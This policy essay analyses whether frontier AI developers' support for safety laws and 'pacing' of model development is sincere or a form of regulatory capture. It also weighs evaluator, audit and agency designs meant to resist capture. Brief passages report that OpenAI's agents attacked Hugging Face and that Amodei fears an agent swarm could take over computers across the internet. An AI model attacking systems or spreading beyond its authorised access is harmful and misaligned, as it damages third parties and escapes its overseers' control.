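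Supporting controls on chip exports to China risks angering Nvidia, a powerful company that agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes how he and Jensen Huang have disagreed about such sales all year. But the risk was probably modest, because Nvidia has good reason to keep supplying one of its largest indirect customers whatever Amodei says about China.

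Anthropic has pushed to keep and tighten the controls, which suit it, but it didn't create them. The Biden administration introduced the main ones in October 2022, before Claude was on sale, because of concerns about military competition that many officials in both parties shared.

Anthropic limited its own sales in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms based in China or in other countries where it does not offer Claude, even if the customer operated elsewhere. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been 4% of annual revenue at the time and about fifty times the assumed cost of complying with SB 53.

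No rival had to do the same, and some could pick up the customers Anthropic turned away. Few companies give up 4% of their sales just to look good. Still, the policy helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's answers, and it made the company more credible in Washington when it argued for export controls. The 4% figure comes from Anthropic itself. Refusing customers is also a business decision, so it is evidence of what Anthropic will give up by choice, but not of whether it would support a law that took away as much.

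### The quarrel with the White House

In March 2026, Anthropic told a court that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, part of a dispute over military uses of Claude, could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. This is the largest estimate anyone has given of the financial cost of Anthropic's principles.

The dispute was about the terms of a contract, although the company's defenders sometimes treat it as a consequence of supporting regulation. The export controls of June 2026 are not a clear case of such a consequence either, since officials gave security reasons and delayed OpenAI's model too. Sacks's attacks are the only part of the quarrel that clearly followed from Anthropic's support for AI laws, and nobody has estimated how much damage they did.

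Harm to a developer also has to be foreseeable to be evidence of its motives. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it could not have known that the government would blacklist it half a year later. By 2026 it knew how hostile officials could be, and it still asked Congress for a law much stricter than SB 53. That request is better evidence of its motives than the endorsement. It is not conclusive, because a company can benefit under one administration from having faced hostility under the last, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027.

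### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which could cost AI companies far more than an audit. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that they must slow how fast they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

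Under his plan, each frontier developer would first give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments such as China's. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the call within hours, while Huang dissented, and that Washington then called it a hoax.

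The second essay, published on November 30, turned the plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when training or internal use begins, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
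- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Regulators could block a model whose abilities had grown without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. It also postponed its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them.

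### How much would the waiting cost?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. The table uses that assumption and also assumes that a generation takes 120 days without any wait.

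| Wait after each new model | Total over six generations | Increase in the length of a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 12% |
| 60 days | 360 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 540 days | 75% |

These are upper limits, because the company's people and older models can continue research during the wait. A 14-day wait may slow Anthropic very little if it would have spent the first two weeks testing the new model anyway. The programmer Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, is more charitable and thinks even 14 days could stop a runaway loop in which each model starts on its successor without review. He may be right, but an effective safety measure can place little burden on a developer, and proposing such a measure is weak evidence of the developer's motives.

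The six-week training delay probably costs more. Amodei points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If all such growth depended on new models, a company running six weeks late would earn about 16% less in a given quarter, or $2.8 billion out of $17 billion. The true figure must be much lower, since existing models also attract new customers. A company might also postpone a training run because it was short of chips, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

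Investors did not seem to expect a loss. Anthropic's shares, which had recently begun trading, were up about 8% to $98.85 early on the day the second essay appeared. Rose similarly used share prices to show that trucking firms had profited from regulation. One share's rise on one morning is much weaker evidence than Rose had, particularly as this share had already risen more than 10% in the days before, from below its initial price of $83. Still, it does not suggest that investors saw the plan as a great sacrifice.

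The 60-to-90-day wait would be a real burden, and Anthropic has not adopted it voluntarily. That is defensible, because a company that waited three months after every model while its competitors did not would soon fall behind, and the public would gain little if a less careful developer took the lead. But the more burdensome version of the proposal would therefore bind Anthropic only if it also bound its competitors.

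### Would a slowdown protect the leader?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's fears are genuine but says every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic.

Whether a waiting period benefits the leader depends on who has to wait. Suppose one developer is 90 days ahead of another. If both have to wait 60 days before each release, the second stays 90 days behind. If only the leader has to wait, the gap shrinks to 30 days after one generation and disappears during the next. Amodei's proposed law would cover companies at or near the frontier, which presumably includes a rival 90 days behind, so the gap would stay the same.

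But without a waiting period, the race may favor the leader. If new models do speed up research, the leader gets the best model first and could pull further ahead with each generation. A rule that stops the leader from using that model straight away removes its greatest advantage. OpenAI's support makes more sense on this view, since a company in second place has little reason to back a rule that keeps it there.

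Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei thinks the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and three 60-day waits would use up a 6-month lead. The waiting period therefore appears to put every American developer at a disadvantage, including his own company, Anthropic. But he pairs it with tighter export controls, which would slow the Chinese companies too, so the whole package would set Anthropic back less than the waiting period alone.

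Amodei's earlier record also counts against the suggestion that he adopted the idea to defend a lead. Alexander (2026) documents in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei argued about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. The adviser he hired that year, Page Hedley, outlined a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

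Alexander concludes that the capture story is "clearly false". The record shows that Amodei wanted coordination when he had no company to protect, but not that the form of coordination he prefers in 2026 is free of self-interest. Alexander's other evidence is about the danger of AI rather than any particular rule. It includes a survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

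### Is pacing a cartel?

Other critics object mainly to competitors agreeing to produce less. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), The Patriot Post asked who would benefit most from the rules. A column that ran in several conservative outlets, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) in The Alpena News, used the airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board as a comparison. The board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major airline, in 40 years. The Patriot Post also published the column and chose this line as its summary: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

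It is reasonable to suspect self-interest when AI developers propose slowing down together, because a company might want this to raise its profits as well as out of fear of the technology. Suppose two developers each make $10 billion a year while racing. If both slow down, they save on research and each makes $12 billion. If only one slows down, it makes $4 billion and the other makes $15 billion. Neither will slow down alone, but each would sign an agreement that bound them both, even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. If slowing down together would instead lower their profits, because customers pay mostly for new abilities, signing would be a sacrifice. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a joint slowdown would raise or lower their profits.

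The instant support of four company heads in September is poor evidence of sincerity, because none of them had to do anything unless the others did, and the plan was unlikely to become law soon with Washington hostile. The November essay did little to improve its prospects at first. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, in National Review, that the essay met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, though a Democratic Congress may be more receptive.

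The US Justice Department challenged a similar agreement in 1969, when it sued the country's largest car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing devices to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Their shared delay harmed the public by postponing cleaner cars. Amodei argues that delay would now protect the public, but a court could not easily tell a useful joint delay from a harmful one, and companies should not be the ones to decide. He concedes in the September essay that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs the government's support.

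He also wrote there that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That could give companies a reason to accept the plan, but it weakens the case for calling the plan a costly signal.

A waiting period written into a statute would avoid the legal problem. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned together for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not stop competitors from jointly seeking legislation, even if they mean to hurt a rival. Developers can therefore lobby together for a pacing statute without breaking antitrust law. This answers the column's complaint about suspending antitrust law, but it also means that antitrust law offers no protection if the statute is bad, so legislators would have to judge that for themselves.

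The comparison with the airlines is only partly fair. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly, while a fixed wait keeps no one out of the market. The power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities is more like the board's, because a regulator that measured safety badly could use it to hold back a challenger for years.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf's main objection is that letting the AI industry shape its own regulation is a mistake, whatever its leaders intend. That objection would apply even if pacing cost Anthropic a fortune. Timothy Noah agrees, and in his New Republic article *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), he warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf also complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

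This described SB 53 well, and also the September essay's embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had just committed to. It fits the November proposals less well. Anthropic waits 14 days and proposes a law that would make it wait at least 60. It also asks for outsiders to have the legal power to stop its training runs, which no company has voluntarily given anyone. Karpf's warning that the plan amounts to self-regulation is also somewhat weaker now, because government testers or licensed firms would enforce most of it.

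Karpf has a stronger case about the choice of what to limit. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman published a shorter one, which Reece also discusses. They proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, whereas Amodei would limit how quickly models improve. They also described a training pause OpenAI had made earlier in the year, and they want companies to share each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

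A limit on the speed of improvement most restricts the company improving fastest, while a ceiling most restricts the company that will reach it first. Each company may sincerely believe the limit it chose is best, but each also knows its own research plans, which legislators do not. A legislature that picks either approach also unintentionally chooses which company to slow down most.

No developer has proposed the most demanding limits on the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He gives serious reasons, including the danger that authoritarian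 states would build powerful AI first, but a pause would also cost Anthropic far more than anything he supports.

### Does capture theory apply to AI?

In his December post about SB 1047, Amodei accepts that regulatory capture happens in some industries but thinks critics misapply the idea to AI. In the November essay, he writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The grid supports some of this.

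| What Anthropic supported or did | Extra cost to Anthropic | Cost to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Very small, since it already published most of the documents | About the same for large developers |
| SB 315 | Small, apart from the risk of a bad audit | About the same for large developers |
| Massachusetts evaluations | Moderate | Similar, or higher for a company less used to outsiders |
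| Chip export controls | Small, apart from friction with Nvidia | Heavy for Chinese developers and for Nvidia |
| Refusing Chinese-owned customers | Perhaps $200 million a year or more | None |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Large, unless a joint slowdown saves money | Similar near the frontier; none for start-ups |
| A 14-day wait and a six-week delay | Uncertain; small for the wait, larger for the delay | None |

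If Anthropic were mainly trying to raise barriers against American start-ups, its proposals should burden them heavily and Anthropic only lightly. None of the state laws does this, and neither does pacing. Export controls do, but they hold back Chinese competitors, and the government had its own reasons for them. Amodei is mostly right about the charge that Sacks and Andreessen make.

His general claim is much too broad. The clearest sacrifices in the table are things Anthropic did on its own, and the laws it supported before 2026 required little that it wasn't already doing. The table also covers only one company's public positions. OpenAI's training pause might be comparable to Anthropic's delay, unless OpenAI had another reason for it, such as repairing the controls that had failed. But OpenAI also supported the Illinois liability shield, which would have taken away victims' claims without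 requiring any sacrifice from OpenAI. When one developer proposes a rule that would burden it, that is no evidence that other developers aren't trying to weaken the rules, or that the same developer isn't doing so in a private draft.

The 60-to-90-day wait will be the best test so far of whether developers will support rules that burden them. With a Democratic Congress, a pacing bill could have a real chance of passing in 2027, so developers that support it will risk having to follow it. A developer that wanted only the goodwill would then start objecting to details, such as which models count as significantly more capable or when the 60 days begin.

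## How can lawmakers use developers' knowledge without being captured?

If Congress passes a waiting period, someone will have to decide which new models count as significantly more capable than the last, and developers' researchers know most about that. Lawmakers will have to ask those researchers, but they can make sure that someone else can check the answer and that the company doesn't control who checks it.

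### Expertise inside government

A government with its own specialists depends less on companies to explain what a test found or what a precaution would cost. Such expertise mainly guards against rule-weakening capture, because officials who cannot judge whether a safeguard is impractical have little choice but to believe the company. It can also prevent barriers, because an official who knows that a $200,000 test works can ask why Halden prefers one that costs $3 million.

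Britain built such a team quickly. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million in initial funding, offered salaries of up to about £145,000, and hired researchers from the companies it would be testing. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But no British law requires developers to give the institute their models. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to testing before release, and Politico reported the following April that most had not yet allowed it. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A company can still withhold its next model from testers who embarrassed it over the last one. A legal right of access would remove this reason for testers to soften their criticism.

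The American counterpart, a small unit in the Commerce Department, has had more trouble with its own government than with companies. In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, then replaced him with Chris Fall before he had started (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned three months later (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told the unit to stop publishing its test results, and asked them to let publication continue as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

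By November the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the unit's staff had also been answering informally to a White House office. This is not regulatory capture, since no company seems to have caused it. But it would help a company that wanted weak rules, because a testing office that cannot publish or keep a director is easy to ignore.

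The unit also relies on industry for some of its tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, built in partnership with the unit. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A government that uses the test to judge Meta's models should be able to build one of its own, even if Scale's is excellent. OpenAI's June proposal would deepen this reliance because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, it leaves the unit to develop the missing evaluation methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating.

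Independence from developers would cost Congress fairly little. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, authorised $100 million a year for the unit, about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act instead gives most of the work to a new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the under secretary's office in a single line of the bill's definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special pay, but gives it 180 days to write three sets of regulations. If it has to do this with borrowed staff, it will probably start from whatever text the developers send it.

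### An experiment with pollution auditors

Governments often leave inspection to private firms, and the inspected company usually chooses and pays the inspector. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

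Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

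The researchers and the state regulator took 473 plants and randomly put about half under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
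- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that could not dismiss them, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors.

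Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants account for part of that drop, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The number of plants obeying the limit hardly changed. The worst polluters cleaned up most, and they were also the ones the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was only slightly over.

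Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. It is still unusually good evidence that an inspector's honesty depends on who hires and pays the inspector. It also suggests that certification and rotation are not enough, since Gujarat already had both.

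### The credit-rating comparison

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the early 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the borrowers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

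Bad models of house prices might also have contributed to the bad ratings, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the way agencies were paid mattered too. One compared ratings of the same companies by a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The other study found that, within one agency, the team monitoring old ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business.

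The remedies after the crisis were weak. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general made borrowers pay rating agencies upfront, so an agency no longer lost its fee by giving a poor rating, but it could still lose the next contract. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities, similar to what researchers were trying in Gujarat. The final law called for a study instead, and no such board exists.

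An evaluator of AI models could face the same temptation. Let V be the profit from future contracts that it wins by being lenient, p the chance that someone catches it, and L what it loses if caught. Leniency pays if

V > p × L

Suppose leniency is worth $5 million to the evaluator and losing its licence would cost it $30 million. If officials recheck 20% of its work and a recheck exposes leniency half the time, the chance of being caught, p, is 10% and the expected loss is $3 million, less than the gain from leniency. Rechecking 40% of the work would raise the expected loss to $6 million and make honesty the better choice. If the developer could not choose its evaluator, the value of leniency, V, would fall to almost nothing, and even occasional checks would be enough.

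### Assigning evaluators to AI developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose their own evaluators from a licensed list. The bill has some good protections. An evaluator would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a more favorable version first. Officials could order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, though the bill would not require them to do this regularly or to use a different evaluator. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), Congress's auditors would report every year on whether evaluators remain independent of the industry.

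*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a plan much closer to the Gujarat system. Government staff would examine every large developer at first. Private evaluators would join only once officials certified that enough good ones existed. In the last phase, the developer would choose one evaluator for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between the two evaluators' reports would trigger a review.

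| System | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays the evaluator | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central fund | Independent engineers, 20% of readings |
| Credit ratings | The borrower | The borrower | Investors, usually too late |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | Officials, if they order it |
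| ARI, final phase | The developer chooses one, the government the other | The developers, through a central fund | The government, a share of examinations |

These safeguards mainly address rule-weakening capture, though they would also stop a large developer from hiring the firm that writes the tests for its rivals. They would be harder to run in AI than in Gujarat, where engineers could return to the same pipe and measure the same pollutant. Another team could repeat Halden's $3 million test, and rechecking one test in five would add an average of $600,000 to the price of each. But a second reading cannot settle whether a company's safety plan is adequate, because that is a judgement.

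The market is also tiny. ARI would limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer, but an evaluator that worked only for five covered developers would get at least 20% of its income from one of them, however the work was divided. Its staff might also hope for a job with one of the five. Whoever assigns the evaluators could favour lenient ones, which is a reason to choose them by lot from those qualified.

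The most polluting plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because an honest report could get them shut down. If an AI law sets no penalty for developers whose evaluations turn out badly, a developer can give honest evaluators access and ignore what they find.

### Private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes giving private bodies much more of the work. Governments would set the goals, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy their services. The regulators would compete to find the best methods. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the idea is older than the company. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets?* (2020) already quoted Hadfield and Clark's call for a "formal, publicized procedure for regulating the regulator."

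Ball (2025) made the scheme voluntary in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote before joining OpenAI. A developer that met a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers do by misusing its models. The body would oversee the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because Ball expects the idea of a single finished model to go out of date. It could also help competitors exchange safety information that antitrust law may stop them from sharing directly. That would be useful, but exchanging plans through the body could also make it easier for them to collude.

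State legislatures have started to try versions of this. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five private verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that offered a liability shield failed, and Virginia has told a commission to study the idea.

Private bodies could solve the expertise problem better than an ordinary agency because they can pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* predicts that the bill's licensed evaluators will attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes.

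The licensed bodies could compete by being lenient, a danger Charlie Bullock saw in Anthropic's draft. A shield from lawsuits would make this worse, because if every body can grant the same shield, developers have the most reason to choose the least demanding body. Ball includes safeguards against this, and both versions rely on the government to withdraw a bad body's licence.

The government would first have to notice that the body was bad. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from a non-profit that promotes the model, explains that officials would set outcomes and leave the methods to experts. This works when the outcome is common enough to count, such as injuries in a factory. Suppose strict oversight keeps the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and lax oversight lets it rise to 1%. The chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe is

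0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% under strict oversight

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% under lax oversight

So the lax body would have a 90% chance of a perfect record after a decade. To tell the two apart sooner, officials would have to understand the methods, which would take much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to save them from hiring. Hadfield seems to accept part of this. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, she and Freedman agree that private governance cannot replace what only government can do.

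AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer loses money if it is too lenient, but an evaluator usually does not. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent. It began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s with support from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Insurance would suit harms of up to perhaps a few billion dollars. It would help much less with a $1 trillion catastrophe, because an insurer, like a developer, can lose only what it has, and there are no past catastrophes to base premiums on. A small developer might also pay a higher premium than an established one because it has no track record, which would make it harder to enter the market even if nobody intended that.

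### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulation works better when regulators and companies cooperate, but that the repeated dealings and trust that produce cooperation also produce capture. Their solution, tripartism, is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to take the company to court. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that became too friendly with the company could lose it.

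Tripartism could counter either kind of capture. A consumer group could object to a weak rule, and a group for start-ups or open-source programmers could object to one that only large firms can meet. A group with tripartite rights would have attended the workshops that large developers had with the drafters of the European code of practice.

There is less evidence for tripartism than for changing how auditors are paid. American insurance regulators have long paid for consumer representatives to attend their national meetings, but nobody has tested such a scheme as rigorously as the Gujarat reform was tested. Research on public comments gives some indirect support. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which businesses had more influence than others on final rules, and a survey in which 115 former environmental regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Civil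 society groups already cite many sources in AI dockets, but they lack information that only developers have, such as unpublished test results. Tripartism would give them access to it.

Groups that monitor developers' negotiations need funding as much as they need a seat at the table. A levy of $2 million a year on each of five developers would raise $10 million a year, enough for 40 specialists at $250,000 each. The groups would then not depend on any one company's goodwill, as they might if the company made the grants itself. Public First Action, with $40 million from Anthropic, may be entirely sincere, but it would be a poor choice to monitor Anthropic's negotiations.

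Choosing the groups would be contentious because people who fear human extinction, people who worry about biased hiring software and people who publish open-weight models want different things from a regulator, and one seat cannot represent them all. A public-interest group can also settle for too little, as Glantz and colleagues thought health campaigners did over tobacco. Each additional group that reads confidential test results on weapons also makes a leak more likely. Limiting access to a few cleared staff, from groups that the legislature reselects every few years, seems a reasonable compromise.

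### Open drafts, open meetings and job moves

Legislators could publish any text a company gives them and name the company when a clause from it goes into a bill. Officials could also publish whom they meet and on what subject. Either practice would expose a deleted $200,000 test as readily as a weakened penalty, but a register of meetings is less useful because it does not record what anyone said. Critics took only a weekend to find the worst clauses in Anthropic's leaked draft, and they would presumably have been as quick if Congress had published it.

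The American government has recently moved the other way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of leading companies agreed in September on voluntary standards that include independent audits, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Outsiders have no way to find out whether the tests favor the companies that agreed to them.

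Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how a model helped to design a weapon could help somebody build one, but developers can easily use this as an excuse to withhold too much. The FRONTIER Act handles this sensibly. A developer may black out parts of an evaluator's report before publishing it, but a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports can challenge the cuts, and a federal official must then rule on them within 30 days.

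Limits on job moves are meant to stop officials from going easy on a future employer, but research on whether officials do this is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents, and lower-quality ones, to firms that later hired them. A 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, mostly found the opposite. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had tended to enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps to show how good they were. An AI evaluator's position looks more like the patent examiner's, because the companies being evaluated are also the likely future employers.

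A strict ban on moving from government to industry would deter many of the best candidates. For example, a researcher who could earn $600,000 at a developer and $200,000 in government would lose up to $800,000 if she were barred from the industry for two years after leaving government. Paying her during a shorter break would cost the public far less than relying on evaluators who know nothing about the models. Officials who come from developers should also sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. ARI would limit moves by private evaluators as well as government staff, which is wise if evaluators will recruit from the companies they assess.

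### Small firms, state laws and scheduled review

Duties that grow with a company's size are the most direct protection against capture that raises barriers to entry, and the existing American frontier laws include them. Lawmakers could do more for firms just above a threshold, which bear the heaviest burden. A government laboratory could run the expensive tests for developers with less than, say, $2 billion in revenue. At Halden's price of $3 million per test, ten tests a year would cost the public $30 million. Large developers might lobby for the subsidy too, so the statute would have to include the revenue limit.

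An incumbent could use one clause in ARI's plan to keep out competitors. The regulator would update its minimum standards partly from what developers have shown to be feasible, and the level of safety could never fall. This is a good defence against companies that quietly drop their promises. But a rich developer could adopt a precaution that costs $200 million a year, show that it works and wait for the regulator to require it of everyone. Salop and Scheffman called this kind of strategy "raising rivals' costs". Before raising a standard, the regulator should have to assess whether a cheaper precaution would work as well, and publish its findings.

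A federal floor protects against weak rules because states can still set stricter ones if industry captures Congress. ARI would let a company satisfy a state's rule by obeying an equally protective federal one, which would remove duplicate paperwork and leave states free to require more. The FRONTIER Act would instead set a ceiling, so states couldn't exceed the federal rules on the subjects it covers. Under a floor, however, a developer may face several strict rules at once, and industry can capture state legislatures too.

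Review dates help because nobody knows yet which duties will prove useful. ARI's whole system would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Renewal would let lawmakers remove requirements that protect only incumbents, but companies could also end the law by preventing a vote. This danger is greatest if the limits on state law outlast the federal duties. Congress could avoid it by making those limits expire first, so that companies wanting a single national rule would have to support renewing a strong one.

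### Is a powerful agency a bigger prize?

Opponents can make the capture argument against any new agency, however lawmakers design it, so it is convenient for a company that would rather have no rules. If fear of capture persuades legislators to drop a needed safety law, the result is the same as if the industry had killed it. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture is useful here, because a law that loses some of its value to industry influence can still be much better than nothing.

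But it follows from Stigler that companies put more effort into capturing a more valuable power. An official who can take a leading model offline for 45 days could cost its developer about $2.1 billion, on the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic. The developer would spend a great deal to influence that official, and so might a competitor that expected to gain its customers. A weak agency that only collects reports would attract far less lobbying.

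Both arguments are right, but the reply assumes that nobody holds the power if there is no agency. In the summer of 2026 the government restricted frontier models even though Congress had created no agency to do so. ARI complains that the government used "unspecified criteria". Companies that wanted a model released had to persuade whoever was in charge at the White House, with no hearing and no published standard. A legal procedure would probably have made that power less attractive to capture.

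Lawmakers can also limit the emergency power without making it useless. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force for a limited time while a judge considered whether there was substantial evidence of severe harm. Courts would get involved sooner than under the FRONTIER Act but later than under Anthropic's draft. If the government let the order lapse, the same developer would lose about $140 million instead of $2.1 billion. If the government went to court, it would have three days to prepare a case against the people who built the model, and it could hardly do that without its own scientists.
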